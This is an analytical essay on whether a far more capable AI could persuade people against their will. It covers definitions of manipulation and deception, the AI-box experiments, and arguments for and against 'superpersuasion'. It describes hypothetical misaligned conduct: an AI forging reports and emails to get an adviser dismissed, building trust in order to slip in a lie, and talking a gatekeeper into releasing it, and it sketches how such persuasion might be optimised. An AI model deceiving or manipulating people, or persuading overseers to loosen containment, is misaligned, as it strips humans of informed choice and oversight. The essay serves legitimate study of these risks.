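# Could a Much More Capable AI Convince Humans of Its Arguments?

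## The question, and how persuasion differs from deception

AI persuasion is the influence that artificial intelligence systems have on what people believe, decide and do. This definition closely follows the *AI Persuasion* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and the risks of AI that has hosted much of the argument about how far such influence could go. The argument usually concerns an extreme case, in which an AI much more capable than any human argues for a conclusion that its listeners reject. The questions are whether it could convince them and whether they should want it to.

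If a much more capable AI changes people's minds, it may be correcting a mistake, which helps them. But people, including clever ones, also become convinced of false things, and an invalid argument can feel as compelling as a valid one to someone who cannot find the flaw. Forum writers have discussed a version of this question in which a superintelligence tries to talk someone out of believing that AI will wipe out humanity. If it succeeds, the danger may never have been real, or the machine may just be very good at arguing. The person it persuaded is badly placed to tell which.

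Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most of the dispute is over the separate question of whether either would also be a superhuman persuader, meaning one clearly better than the best human persuaders. Forum writers call this "superpersuasion".

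### Rival definitions

Some philosophers count only the use of reasons and evidence as persuasion. Most research on AI uses the word more broadly, to mean changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair means or not. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models, uses the broader sense partly because an AI instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods, and researchers need a word for the mixture.

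Jones and Bergen use a set of nested categories. The broadest is influence, which covers any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way the person could in principle resist. It divides into rational persuasion, which works openly through reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Deception is manipulation that induces false beliefs. The narrowest category is strategic deception, in which a system that can produce true answers produces false ones when instructions or rewards favour doing so.

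*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses almost the same classification. It separates persuasion from coercion, which works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of bodily harm, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. It divides persuasion into rational and manipulative kinds and defines both in terms of an AI's outputs. A rationally persuasive output is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's own decision-making.

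In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion much more broadly, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. Their definition doesn't require intent or distinguish fair from unfair persuasion.

Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes three capabilities studied by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming them. Relationship-seeking is producing outputs that encourage users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. This classification treats deception as separate from persuasion rather than as a form of it, though Gausen notes that the three often work together, as when a system lies to win a user over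 or uses rapport to persuade more effectively.

### One adviser, five methods

A case shows why these differences matter. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI tries to convince them that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Over a month, the politician sees a think-tank report that the AI has fabricated and a flood of constituents' emails, some of them synthetic. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, they get the weakest counterarguments available. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

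The scenario is effective partly because it combines so many methods. It helps to separate them and add a couple for comparison. An AI trying to get an official to dismiss an adviser could use a sound argument, true but selected facts, a lie, a bribe, or a record of being right so often that the official simply believes the AI.

In the sound-argument case, the adviser is doing harm, the AI lays out the evidence, including whatever favours the adviser, and the official goes through it and agrees. Every account that includes a category of rational persuasion would put this case in it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, requires that the process leave room for reflection and succeed only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. According to Jones and Bergen, someone persuaded by reasons understands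 how the belief changed and endorses it, whereas a manipulated person looks back and feels "played". Together these accounts suggest a usable test for rational persuasion: the listener can weigh the reasons and evidence, and would still accept them on learning how the persuader chose them.

Passing the test does not guarantee a good result. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded, for good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The category also becomes less clear when the arguer is much more capable. If the official can follow most of the case against the adviser but has to take one difficult step on trust, the argument is only part of what persuades the official.

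The lie seems easiest to classify. The AI forges a report, the official believes it, and the adviser goes. Deception ordinarily means causing a false belief on purpose, by lies or by misleading truths, and this is a plain instance. The difficult part of that definition is "on purpose". Gausen's definition and the one Akbulut and colleagues use both include the word "deliberately". Jones and Bergen leave intent out, though they acknowledge as a shortcoming that their definition is broader than the ordinary one. They leave it out because researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, and because an experimenter often cannot tell why a model produced a falsehood. Some harms, such as the pollution of information sources, also do not depend on whether the model intended to deceive.

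A definition that leaves out intent misses an important difference, though. Suppose the AI reports a secret meeting that the adviser never attended. It may have filled a gap in its information with plausible text, which researchers call hallucination, or it may have invented the meeting to get the adviser sacked. The definition counts both as deception. The narrower category of strategic deception separates them by testing whether the system gives a true account when its instructions or incentives change. That seems the better sense to use for an AI that argues, with its purpose inferred from its behaviour in this way. Some forum writers worry about a case that this sense doesn't count as deception. An AI with no aim of misleading anyone could reach a badly mistaken conclusion, say in moral philosophy, where no clean check exists, and argue for it so brilliantly that its listeners believe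 it.

The Google DeepMind researchers have moved towards including intent in their definitions. Their 2024 definition was based on whether an output is likely to degrade a user's decision-making, while their 2026 definition of manipulation refers to deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. Philosophers have not settled on definitions for human behaviour either. Even lying has no universally accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*.

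The disagreement gets worse when the AI selects facts. Suppose it now says nothing false, but shows the official the adviser's three worst forecasts and leaves out thirty good ones. This is filtered evidence, meaning true evidence chosen by someone who wants the listener to reach a given conclusion. It fails the test for rational persuasion, because an official who learned how the AI had picked the forecasts would want to see the rest. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on how one reads the definitions. The three forecasts are "relevant facts", but using them to represent a whole career also misrepresents information. Jones and Bergen say there may be no clear line when facts are used selectively, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice".

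It may be deception as well. If the official comes away thinking that the adviser is usually wrong, true statements have produced a false belief. The case is less clear if the official just never hears about the good forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of definitions (2008) describes a debate over whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can consist in keeping someone from true ones. The speaker's claimed role matters too. A barrister who selects evidence doesn't trick the court, because everyone there knows which side the barrister is on, whereas the official's AI presents itself as an assistant.

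Whether researchers count selective truth as manipulation affects what they measure. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants who talked to a model that was secretly arguing for one side of a question with a control group who read one-sided information cards. To measure manipulation, they counted eight kinds of cue in the model's responses, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform and a false sense of urgency. The list does not include leaving out contrary facts. On public policy questions, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The design sensibly isolates what conversation adds to partial information. But if selective truth is also manipulation, the 8.8% covers only the cruder kinds.

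Many ways of influencing people are neither sound arguments nor lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with tactics people might try once honest reasons have failed, such as charm, exaggeration, guilt, or putting someone in a mood that makes a choice look more fitting than it is. These tactics have no obvious common feature. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, notes that counterexamples have seriously damaged the accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence, as subverting autonomy, or as bypassing reason. He also criticizes the leading alternative, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The forged report shows the problem with "bypassing reason", because the official may reason impeccably from it. A workable broad definition is that manipulation works by getting around or exploiting a listener's judgment, with or without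 false statements.

It also helps to separate the method from the result. Google DeepMind's public summary (2026) contrasts persuasion that helps people choose in their own interest with manipulation that tricks them into harmful choices. That wording makes it hard to classify a forged report that convinces an official that a disloyal adviser is disloyal, since the official is better off for believing it. Akbulut and colleagues more carefully hold that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it does not respect the person's ability to deliberate, but that its outcome may or may not be harmful.

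The bribe does not fit any of these categories well. The AI says nothing about the adviser's record and offers the official something in return for the dismissal. Because an ordinary bribe can be refused, it falls short of coercion as El-Sayed and colleagues describe it, and it counts as persuasion in their general sense of resistible influence on an action. Yet it is neither of their two kinds of persuasion, because it hides nothing and contains no evidence about the adviser. For Burtell and Woodside, it would not be persuasion at all, since the official's opinion of the adviser does not change. A bribe gives a reason to act but no reason to change a belief. The AI might, however, remark that dismissing the adviser would help the official's re-election. That is a relevant fact if it is simply true, but an offer if the AI can decide whether it comes true.

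Finally, the AI could rely on its track record. It says only that the adviser should go, and the official, remembering the $40 million, agrees. This is deference, which means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without judging the argument. People regularly and sensibly defer to doctors and engineers, because a long record of being right is evidence. But it is evidence about the speaker, and it protects the official only as long as the speaker keeps telling the truth. An AI could build trust through years of good advice, then use it to get a single lie accepted without any other support.

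None of the schemes has a category for deference. Jones and Bergen mention that people may come to defer to models, and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems as a source of vulnerability, but an emotional bond is different from respect for competence. Even an AI that is mediocre at arguing could get the adviser dismissed if the official follows it because it is reliable. One could reasonably object that the official has not been persuaded in any interesting sense, but that is partly a disagreement about what "persuaded" means.

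### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether an AI could "convince" someone often mean different things by the word. The least demanding meaning is a slight shift of opinion. Experiments usually compare this shift with a control group and report it in percentage points, where one point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Gausen puts it at 12 to 16 points for the most advanced models in a study of 77,000 people. A shift of that size could leave the official a little cooler towards the adviser but still far from a dismissal.

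Reversing a firm belief is harder, and it is also hard to measure. Akbulut and colleagues record a "flip" when a participant crosses the midpoint of the scale in the direction the AI was arguing for. Moving from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, but dropping from 95 to 55 does not, even though the change is far larger. So a count of flips does not show how many people gave up a firm belief.

Persuasion can also mean getting a person to do something they had resolved not to do. Burtell and Woodside use a distinction that the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues made in 1953 between opinions, which are a person's usual answers to a question, and attitudes, which are inclinations to approach or avoid something. They think changed attitudes are often more dangerous because they are closer to action. They also warn that an apparent change may not last. Akbulut and colleagues found that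 effects on belief and action differed. On public policy, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no detectable effect on donations. On health, it changed people's preferences but had no detectable effect on either of the two commitments offered. Even these tasks were undemanding, because the petition always matched the view the participant had ended up with, and nobody had to do something they had resolved not to do. The best-known attempt to test that is the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing it.

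Persuading a whole society is a different achievement. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) starts from a remark by Wei Dai, another forum writer, who expected systems that could produce the most convincing arguments available for any conclusion and any target audience. Wei Dai feared that nobody could then join a discussion without putting their own values at risk. Kokotajlo also quotes a third forum writer, Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a security vulnerability. An AI could succeed on this scale without succeeding on the others, since small shifts across millions of voters can decide an election without changing anyone's firm convictions. An AI that has completely won over the official may still fail to persuade the legislature.

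People disagree about AI persuasion partly because they measure it differently, but they also hold three substantively different positions. The boldest is that a far more capable AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything, including people who have resolved not to listen. Sceptics reply that human resistance gives persuasion a low skill ceiling, a level beyond which more ability brings little further success. Others think the height of that ceiling hardly matters, because an AI could achieve its goals with moderate persuasion and earned trust.

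## The view that a far more capable AI could convince almost anyone

The boldest position began as an objection to a safety plan. In the early 2000s, people who worried about advanced AI often proposed building it inside a sealed computer, or "box", where it could affect the world only by exchanging text with its makers. They would let it out once it had convinced them it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later founded LessWrong, thought the people were the plan's weak point. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he gives what he calls the standard reply: "Humans are not secure systems", and a superintelligence will simply persuade someone to release it.

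He uses "secure" roughly as a computer engineer would, to describe a system that keeps to its rules whatever an attacker types into it. Yudkowsky thinks people are not secure in this sense, and that a capable enough mind could talk a person into doing what they had firmly resolved not to do. On his 2002 page about the dispute, a character who speaks for this view claims that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

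The people Yudkowsky argued with replied that they could always just say no. One of them found it hard to imagine "ANY possible combination of words" that would overturn something they had strongly resolved to believe. Yudkowsky answered that this reflected the limits of the person's imagination. If they couldn't think of an argument that would convince them, someone better at searching might find one. He then offered a bet rather than argue further.

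### The AI-box experiment

Two people meet in a private text chat. One plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who has the power and the right to release it. They talk for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The AI player may lie, and may promise anything within the fiction, but can't offer money or any other real-world inducement. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. Afterwards the players reveal only the result, unless both agree to reveal more.

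In the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules afterward, though he says he had already kept to the limits on the AI player in both games. The rules make the game narrower than a real escape, because tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count. One later AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes even though the gatekeeper had, within the fiction, let the AI release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere.

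Yudkowsky played the AI five times and won three. He beat Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002, and would have owed them $10 and $20 respectively if they had held out. Other people then offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three of them, winning the first game and losing the next two. He writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

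The other well-documented record belongs to Tuxedage, a pseudonymous LessWrong user. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) reports two wins, but only the second, against a user called SoundLogic, was as the AI. In the first, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper and won by refusing to let the AI out. Tuxedage had already lost once that January, and LessWrong's index of posts on persuasion lists another post from late September with "lost both games" in its title. At the end of 2013, Tuxedage gave a running record of three wins and three losses, including two new wins. These figures agree only if that record leaves out the game as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage seems to have won three of six games as the AI.

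Justin Corwin ran a much longer series of 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he and Yudkowsky won on "many - but not all" occasions. The article gives no separate figure for Corwin. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible.

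Plenty of gatekeepers have found it easy to refuse. A commenter on Datawitch's post played gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015 and "won with ease". Another gatekeeper who had won wondered how many people never report such a predictable result. Two others offered to play at ten-to-one odds, risking at least $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit on average from that bet. Even Tuxedage, who had come to think winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy", tells gatekeepers in the same post that they should win by default and that exceptions are statistical anomalies.

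### What the games show

A single win is enough to refute the reasoning Yudkowsky was attacking, that people who can't imagine being persuaded can't be persuaded. McFadzean had said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would get him to release it, and a human then got him to do so. Datawitch was just as confident and also lost. The games that gatekeepers won don't change this, because Yudkowsky claimed only that such people may be persuadable. He said the experiment was meant to show this in July 2002, when a member of the mailing list that hosted the debate asked him what it proved.

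In Datawitch's account of the game, Ra, the human playing the AI, was charismatic and smart but "not excessively so", and had one evening. Those who hold the bold view argue that a superintelligence would be faster, more knowledgeable and more intelligent, and could keep talking to a gatekeeper whose full-time job was to listen. If an ordinary clever person can sometimes win with Ra's limits, they conclude, a far more capable AI should win far more often.

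Sceptics have asked how anyone can know what happened in the games. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that readers couldn't conclude from them that they would have held out. This is sensible, since a reader who would resist one approach might have faced another. But it also hides evidence that would settle other doubts. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell if a gatekeeper had taken a bribe, or had conceded to make people take AI risk more seriously. The commenter suggested letting a trusted third party read each log and answer a few such questions in public. Something close to this happened in the SoundLogic game, where another user read the log and confirmed that the game had followed the rules. One of the players in the 2024 game defended secrecy for a different reason, saying that the conversation would have gone differently if they had expected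 to publish it.

Some logs are public. The Alignment Forum's list of experiments includes a game with a published log, played by users called MileyCyrus and Dorikka, and readers of pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) discuss the log of another game. But the logs of Yudkowsky's games, which started the argument, remain private.

The choice of players is a more serious problem for generalizing from these games. At first Yudkowsky played only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That makes his first two wins more impressive in one way, but these players had also volunteered to spend an evening on a thought experiment about superintelligence. A commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether such people are unusually willing to take arguments seriously. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, suggested in 2002 that other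 people should question each gatekeeper in public before the game. Readers could then see how firmly the gatekeeper was resolved, which a declaration of confidence doesn't show.

The games also didn't involve releasing a real AI. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars or a little pride, while a guard who believed that the human race depended on the answer might be much harder to persuade. Yudkowsky's own record is consistent with this, since he won both games at trivial stakes but only one of three at higher ones. The gatekeeper who lost that one later wrote that he had been indifferent to the money and curious about the methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real motive to win. Three games can't establish that, but they are consistent with it. Another commenter on Datawitch's post compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and very rarely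 talk their way out. Prison guards face real stakes, but the inmates are no cleverer than they are.

Datawitch accepts that the game's stakes are lower but replies that the gatekeeper's task is also far easier, because it lasts two hours and the opponent is only human. Datawitch calls the AI players' wins "at least weak evidence" about a superintelligence, but adds that we would have learned little from a successful refusal. Treating the two outcomes differently is reasonable, because someone who is almost sure that a gatekeeper will beat a human learns much more if the gatekeeper loses than if the gatekeeper wins.

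The sceptical gatekeepers mostly agree that a far more capable AI could convince them. The commenter who first offered the ten-to-one odds was betting that no existing person or AI could do it, and added, "I'm not saying an actual superintelligence couldn't do it". So a gatekeeper can be right about human opponents without contradicting Yudkowsky, whose claim was about a superintelligence.

In the comments on Tuxedage's post, SoundLogic was asked whether releasing the AI still seemed like the right decision, and after some thought said no. SoundLogic called the change of mind a "phase", something between a momentary lapse and a lasting change. The game probably fails the usual test for rational persuasion, which is whether a person still endorses the change after learning how it came about. Persuasion of this kind could still defeat a real box, because a gatekeeper only has to be persuaded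 once.

The games show that some confident people give in to a human in a text chat, but not how many would, because players chose to take part and probably reported surprising results more often. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". The claim that an AI could convince almost anyone needs a different argument, based on what an AI could do that a human player can't.

### From the best human persuaders to a better one

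Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues for this view by starting with an AI that can imitate the best human persuaders. He considers this a safe assumption because those people exist, so whatever they do in conversation is possible. He then adds advantages that a machine could have.

The AI would notice and correctly interpret every signal the listener gives, while a human persuader misses many. It would have effectively unlimited time to think, since a fast enough computer could do hours of human-equivalent work during an ordinary pause in conversation. It could draw on a vast store of knowledge, and it would never make a stupid or emotional mistake halfway through. Mowshowitz suggests it could also plan using a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves by trying many possible continuations and concentrating on those that tend to end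 well. The AI would draft several replies, test each on a simulation of the listener, continue each imagined exchange for a few turns, and send the reply that led to the best results on average. It would search again after the real listener answered.

Most of these advantages improve on something good persuaders already do, so the argument doesn't depend on any unknown power over the mind. An AI with all of them would be what Mowshowitz calls a "persuasion monster". He thinks it is fair to ask how early in AI's development such a system would appear, but not whether one could. He also reports that his attempts to convince doubters were highly unpersuasive.

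He repeated the point in *The three AI pills* (2026), where he says he "flat out cannot understand" why anyone would expect advanced AIs to remain relatively unpersuasive, unless they expect AI to stop improving. He thinks this holds even if the AI uses only standard techniques. He sees the doubt as part of a wider mistake of thinking that minds reach their limit at the level of a smart human. He thinks an AI that combined every human mental ability, and used them all faster and in parallel, would outclass everyone even without any ability that humans lack.

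The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a similar conclusion by asking who has the burden of proof. When a sceptic doubted that an AI could be any better at founding cults than the best cult leaders in history, Alexander replied that people shouldn't assume the most extreme level they have seen is the limit. An ancient Athenian might have thought that nothing could get colder than an Athenian winter, but finding the real lower limit of temperature took careful experiment and theory. Alexander also thought the sceptic had underestimated what humans had already achieved, citing Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members in 1919 and became Chancellor of Germany a little over thirteen years later.

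Alexander's first point is a good one. The best persuader so far came from a limited number of people, all with human brains, and there is no special reason why the laws of nature should limit persuasion to exactly that person's level. But this doesn't show how much higher the limit is, and sceptics who believe in a low skill ceiling can reply that it isn't much higher. The historical example is weaker. Alexander concedes that Hitler exploited existing racism and discontent, but objects that these have existed everywhere and there has been only one Hitler. There would also have been only one if his rise had depended on a rare run of luck. And a leader can win over a nation while leaving many determined opponents unpersuaded, so a career like Hitler's is better evidence about mass influence than about changing the mind of a particular person who has resolved not to listen.

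### Combining persuaders who work on different people

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post addresses resistant individuals more directly with an argument about human persuaders. Very effective salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can sometimes get people to agree through talk alone. Each may fail with most people, but if most people are susceptible to at least one of them, an AI with all their abilities could persuade most people. It would not have to be more persuasive in any conversation than the human best suited to persuading that person.

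How much an AI could gain by combining different persuaders' skills depends on how much the groups they persuade overlap. Suppose ten persuaders each succeed with one listener in ten, and an AI can do what all ten do and knows which approach suits which listener. If each persuader wins over a different tenth of the population, the AI would persuade everyone. If their successes are statistically independent, so that being persuaded by one makes a listener no more or less likely to be persuaded by another, the AI would persuade about 65% of people, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If all ten succeed with the same unusually suggestible tenth, the AI would persuade only 10%, the same as each persuader alone.

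The argument therefore depends on how much the group of people one persuader could convince overlaps with the groups others could convince, and the commenter offers no evidence about that. Complete overlap and no overlap both seem unlikely. Some people are probably easier to persuade in general, while others respond to a scientist but not to a preacher. Someone who can be persuaded on one question also may not be persuadable on another. A gifted salesman might talk a person into buying a car, but that person might still never release an AI, whoever asked.

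The same commenter complains that sceptics often attack a claim few people make, that an AI could persuade literally anyone of literally anything. Part of this confusion comes from the word "superpersuasion". Another commenter on the post thought for a year and a half that the idea made no sense, because it seemed to mean ordinary talk that magically produces agreement, until a friend explained that blackmail, bribery and deception were also supposed to count. Some believers do use that wider meaning. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* calls it "trivial" that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion, because it could learn people's secrets and fears and wouldn't need to convince them that what it wanted was good. The wider meaning makes the claim easier to defend, but a person who complies with a blackmailer hasn't accepted their conclusions. The argument from combining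 persuaders is more relevant here because it is about talk.

### What the constructive arguments assume

Mowshowitz's search over conversations is only as good as its simulation of the listener. If the simulation predicts each of a person's replies correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, only about a third of simulated ten-turn conversations will be correct throughout. Replanning after every real reply reduces this problem, since the AI then only needs to choose the best thing to say next. But a program that tests millions of messages on an imperfect model of someone will tend to find ones that succeed because of the model's mistakes and may not persuade the actual person. More searching makes this problem worse, so extra thinking time helps only if the model is accurate enough.

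Its accuracy would depend partly on how much the listener has revealed. Datawitch thought that Ra's personal knowledge had helped, and noted that an AI could read every chat log in which someone had confided in a friend online. A boxed AI might have no such information, because its makers could limit what it read. The bold view is therefore more plausible for an AI that has talked to someone every day for years than for one talking to a stranger.

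To model listeners better, an AI would need feedback, and some forum writers think very little is available. Developers can train an AI to write working code by running the code and rewarding success. They have no comparably easy way to check whether a paragraph changed someone's mind, and a commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that training therefore can't steadily improve persuasion as it improves other skills. The commenter doesn't think social media reach can substitute for that check. Hiring enough people to practise on would be expensive, and an AI that practised by persuading other AIs might learn what works on AIs rather than on people.

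This objection is strong against a claim about the next few years but weaker against one about a superintelligence. Companies already have records of people arguing with chatbots, and in some of them the user explicitly says they have changed their mind. The records are noisy, because people say such things out of politeness, but there are an enormous number of them. General intelligence might also provide much of the skill without special practice, or an AI might persuade people through what it knows and need little social skill. Readers of the same post were already arguing about experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than championship debaters, partly because the models presented more facts.

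It is also uncertain whether the skills would combine. Knowledge, patience and quick thinking probably would, since having one rarely interferes with another. Personal styles may conflict, because some listeners trust a speaker for being blunt and others for being gentle. An AI could present a different manner to each, but the listeners might discover this if they talked to each other. Much of what makes the best human persuaders effective may not be conversational skill. One commenter on the post notes that people are most persuasive in person, and a preacher or politician also has a reputation, followers and years of shared history with an audience. An AI that imitated their words over text would reproduce only part of this.

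## The view that human resistance sets a low limit

Sceptics can grant an AI every skill on Mowshowitz's list and still doubt that it could convince people who don't want to be convinced. If people are very hard to persuade, the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what skill can achieve. Sceptics have made four independent arguments for this view, based on human evolution, the kind of skill that persuasion is, the poor results of human campaigns, and the opposition that persuaders provoke.

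### Evolved resistance

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gives a short version of the evolutionary argument. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate a person. She concludes only that someone we don't trust should find it hard to talk us into important changes of action in a short conversation. She adds that deliberate attempts to find stronger methods have had little success. Her example is MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, though she has the impression that the CIA didn't run it very carefully.

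The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. In a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explains that communication evolves to last only if both senders and receivers benefit from it on average. If either group doesn't benefit, it evolves to stop taking part, much as cave animals lose their sight. Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything, so listening must have benefited them, and it could only have done so if they were fairly good at distinguishing useful messages from harmful ones.

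Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, which is Mercier's example of a message worth believing. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can take the jumping as proof that the animal would outrun them. A foetus has no similar way to prove how much food it needs. The foetus and its mother release huge amounts of hormones to counter each other, and the mother ends up providing about as much food as she would have anyway.

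Barnes describes an arms race in which selection favors both manipulating others and resisting manipulation, and defenders don't always win. Mercier thinks this picture is mistaken because it assumes our ancestors started out gullible. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, since they have little reason to trust one another. If our common ancestor was similar, humans started out suspicious and became more open as they got better at checking what they heard. Mercier calls the result "open vigilance".

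Mercier's theory supports this view less than sceptics might want. It holds that people resist bad arguments but change their views a lot in response to good ones. In experiments with trick questions in logic or mathematics, people who feel sure of a wrong answer change their minds quite easily when someone shows them why another answer is correct. So the theory doesn't imply a limit on how far an AI with sound arguments could move people. Whether it implies a limit for an AI with unsound arguments depends on whether listeners can find the flaws, and our ancestors never had to check the arguments of anyone far cleverer than themselves.

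The argument is also about averages, so listening can benefit people overall even if a skilled liar sometimes does a listener great harm. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book agrees that people are discerning, but doubts his further claim that this makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful.

The main reply is that these defences evolved against human speakers. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) conjectures that AI-written text may fail to trigger the mechanisms people use to judge a speaker's reliability, while its imitation of scientific writing gets past their checks on content. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites more direct evidence that the fluency of language models often weakens people's vigilance, and that their vigilance towards AI varies, partly with how familiar or neutral the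 system seems.

Judging trustworthiness by signs of effort is one defence that may not work against an AI. In a LessWrong thread on superhuman persuasion, a commenter pointed out that someone who answers a question with 600 words may seem trustworthy because of the effort it took. An AI can write 600 words with almost no effort. By Mercier's own reasoning about gazelles, a signal is worth trusting only while it is hard to fake. The commenter didn't know whether the effect would disappear once readers knew that a machine had written the answer.

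People can also learn to distrust a source, which is much faster than evolving to distrust it. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants followed an AI's advice less over repeated interactions once they had found it unreliable. But this protects people only after they have discovered that the AI is unreliable. The politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* has little reason to check, because the AI's other advice has been so good. Even that post expresses doubt that such an AI could persuade anyone that 1+1=3.

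Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, compared the modern flood of information to junk food. Our ancestors' tastes led them to a healthy diet but didn't evolve to cope with crisps that thousands of food scientists helped design. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But if a small daily error is enough to make someone overweight, a small daily bias in the advice they take from an AI could also add up. Mercier also thinks the main problem today is that people reject true information, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory has nearly always heard the correct account somewhere.

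Wiblin also asked about "silver-tongued" AIs that write more persuasively than any human. Mercier wasn't worried, mainly because attention is scarce and people already ignore most of what others write for them, though he said he knew little about language models. Scarce attention is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of brilliant articles would change public opinion, but it doesn't protect a gatekeeper or an official who is already talking to the AI.

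### Noise and the skill ceiling

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who started the LessWrong thread, argues that some activities have much higher skill ceilings than others. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling, because two competent players always draw. Medicine and law have moderately high ones. In chess and mathematics the ceiling is so high that a tiny group dominates everyone else. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks such activities are rare and typically have clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Persuasion has none of these, and the people it targets adapt and resist.

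A simple model shows how noise can produce a low ceiling. Suppose two persuaders compete, and a coin flip decides 80% of their contests while skill decides the other 20%. A perfect persuader wins every contest that skill decides and half the rest, or 60% overall. This is a lead of only about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and further ability cannot increase it.

Luck is fixed in this model, but what looks like luck to one persuader may be predictable to another who knows more about the listener. If better knowledge cut the share decided by luck from 80% to 40%, the perfect persuader would win 80% of the contests. One commenter in the thread made this kind of objection, but accepted a low ceiling for mass persuasion, since a message meant for everyone can be tailored only to a few broad facts about the population. An individual offers far more detail, and many people have put a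 great deal of it online. The commenter guessed that someone with enough of this information could persuade you better than you could persuade yourself, and thought that clearly superhuman persuasion of individuals might be achievable within five years.

Another commenter thought almost the reverse, that mass persuasion plainly works because people who have been won over put pressure on others. This commenter considered individual persuasion unreliable, since many people resist cults and conmen. But an AI that was slightly more persuasive with each person than the human best suited to persuade them could talk to huge numbers of people separately and benefit from the social pressure too. A third commenter imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with each voter, volunteering opinions that the voter already holds. Politicians can't do this, so they give vague speeches that many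 people can agree with. An AI could do it, so a low limit on how well speeches persuade is little evidence of a low limit for an AI that can talk privately with everyone.

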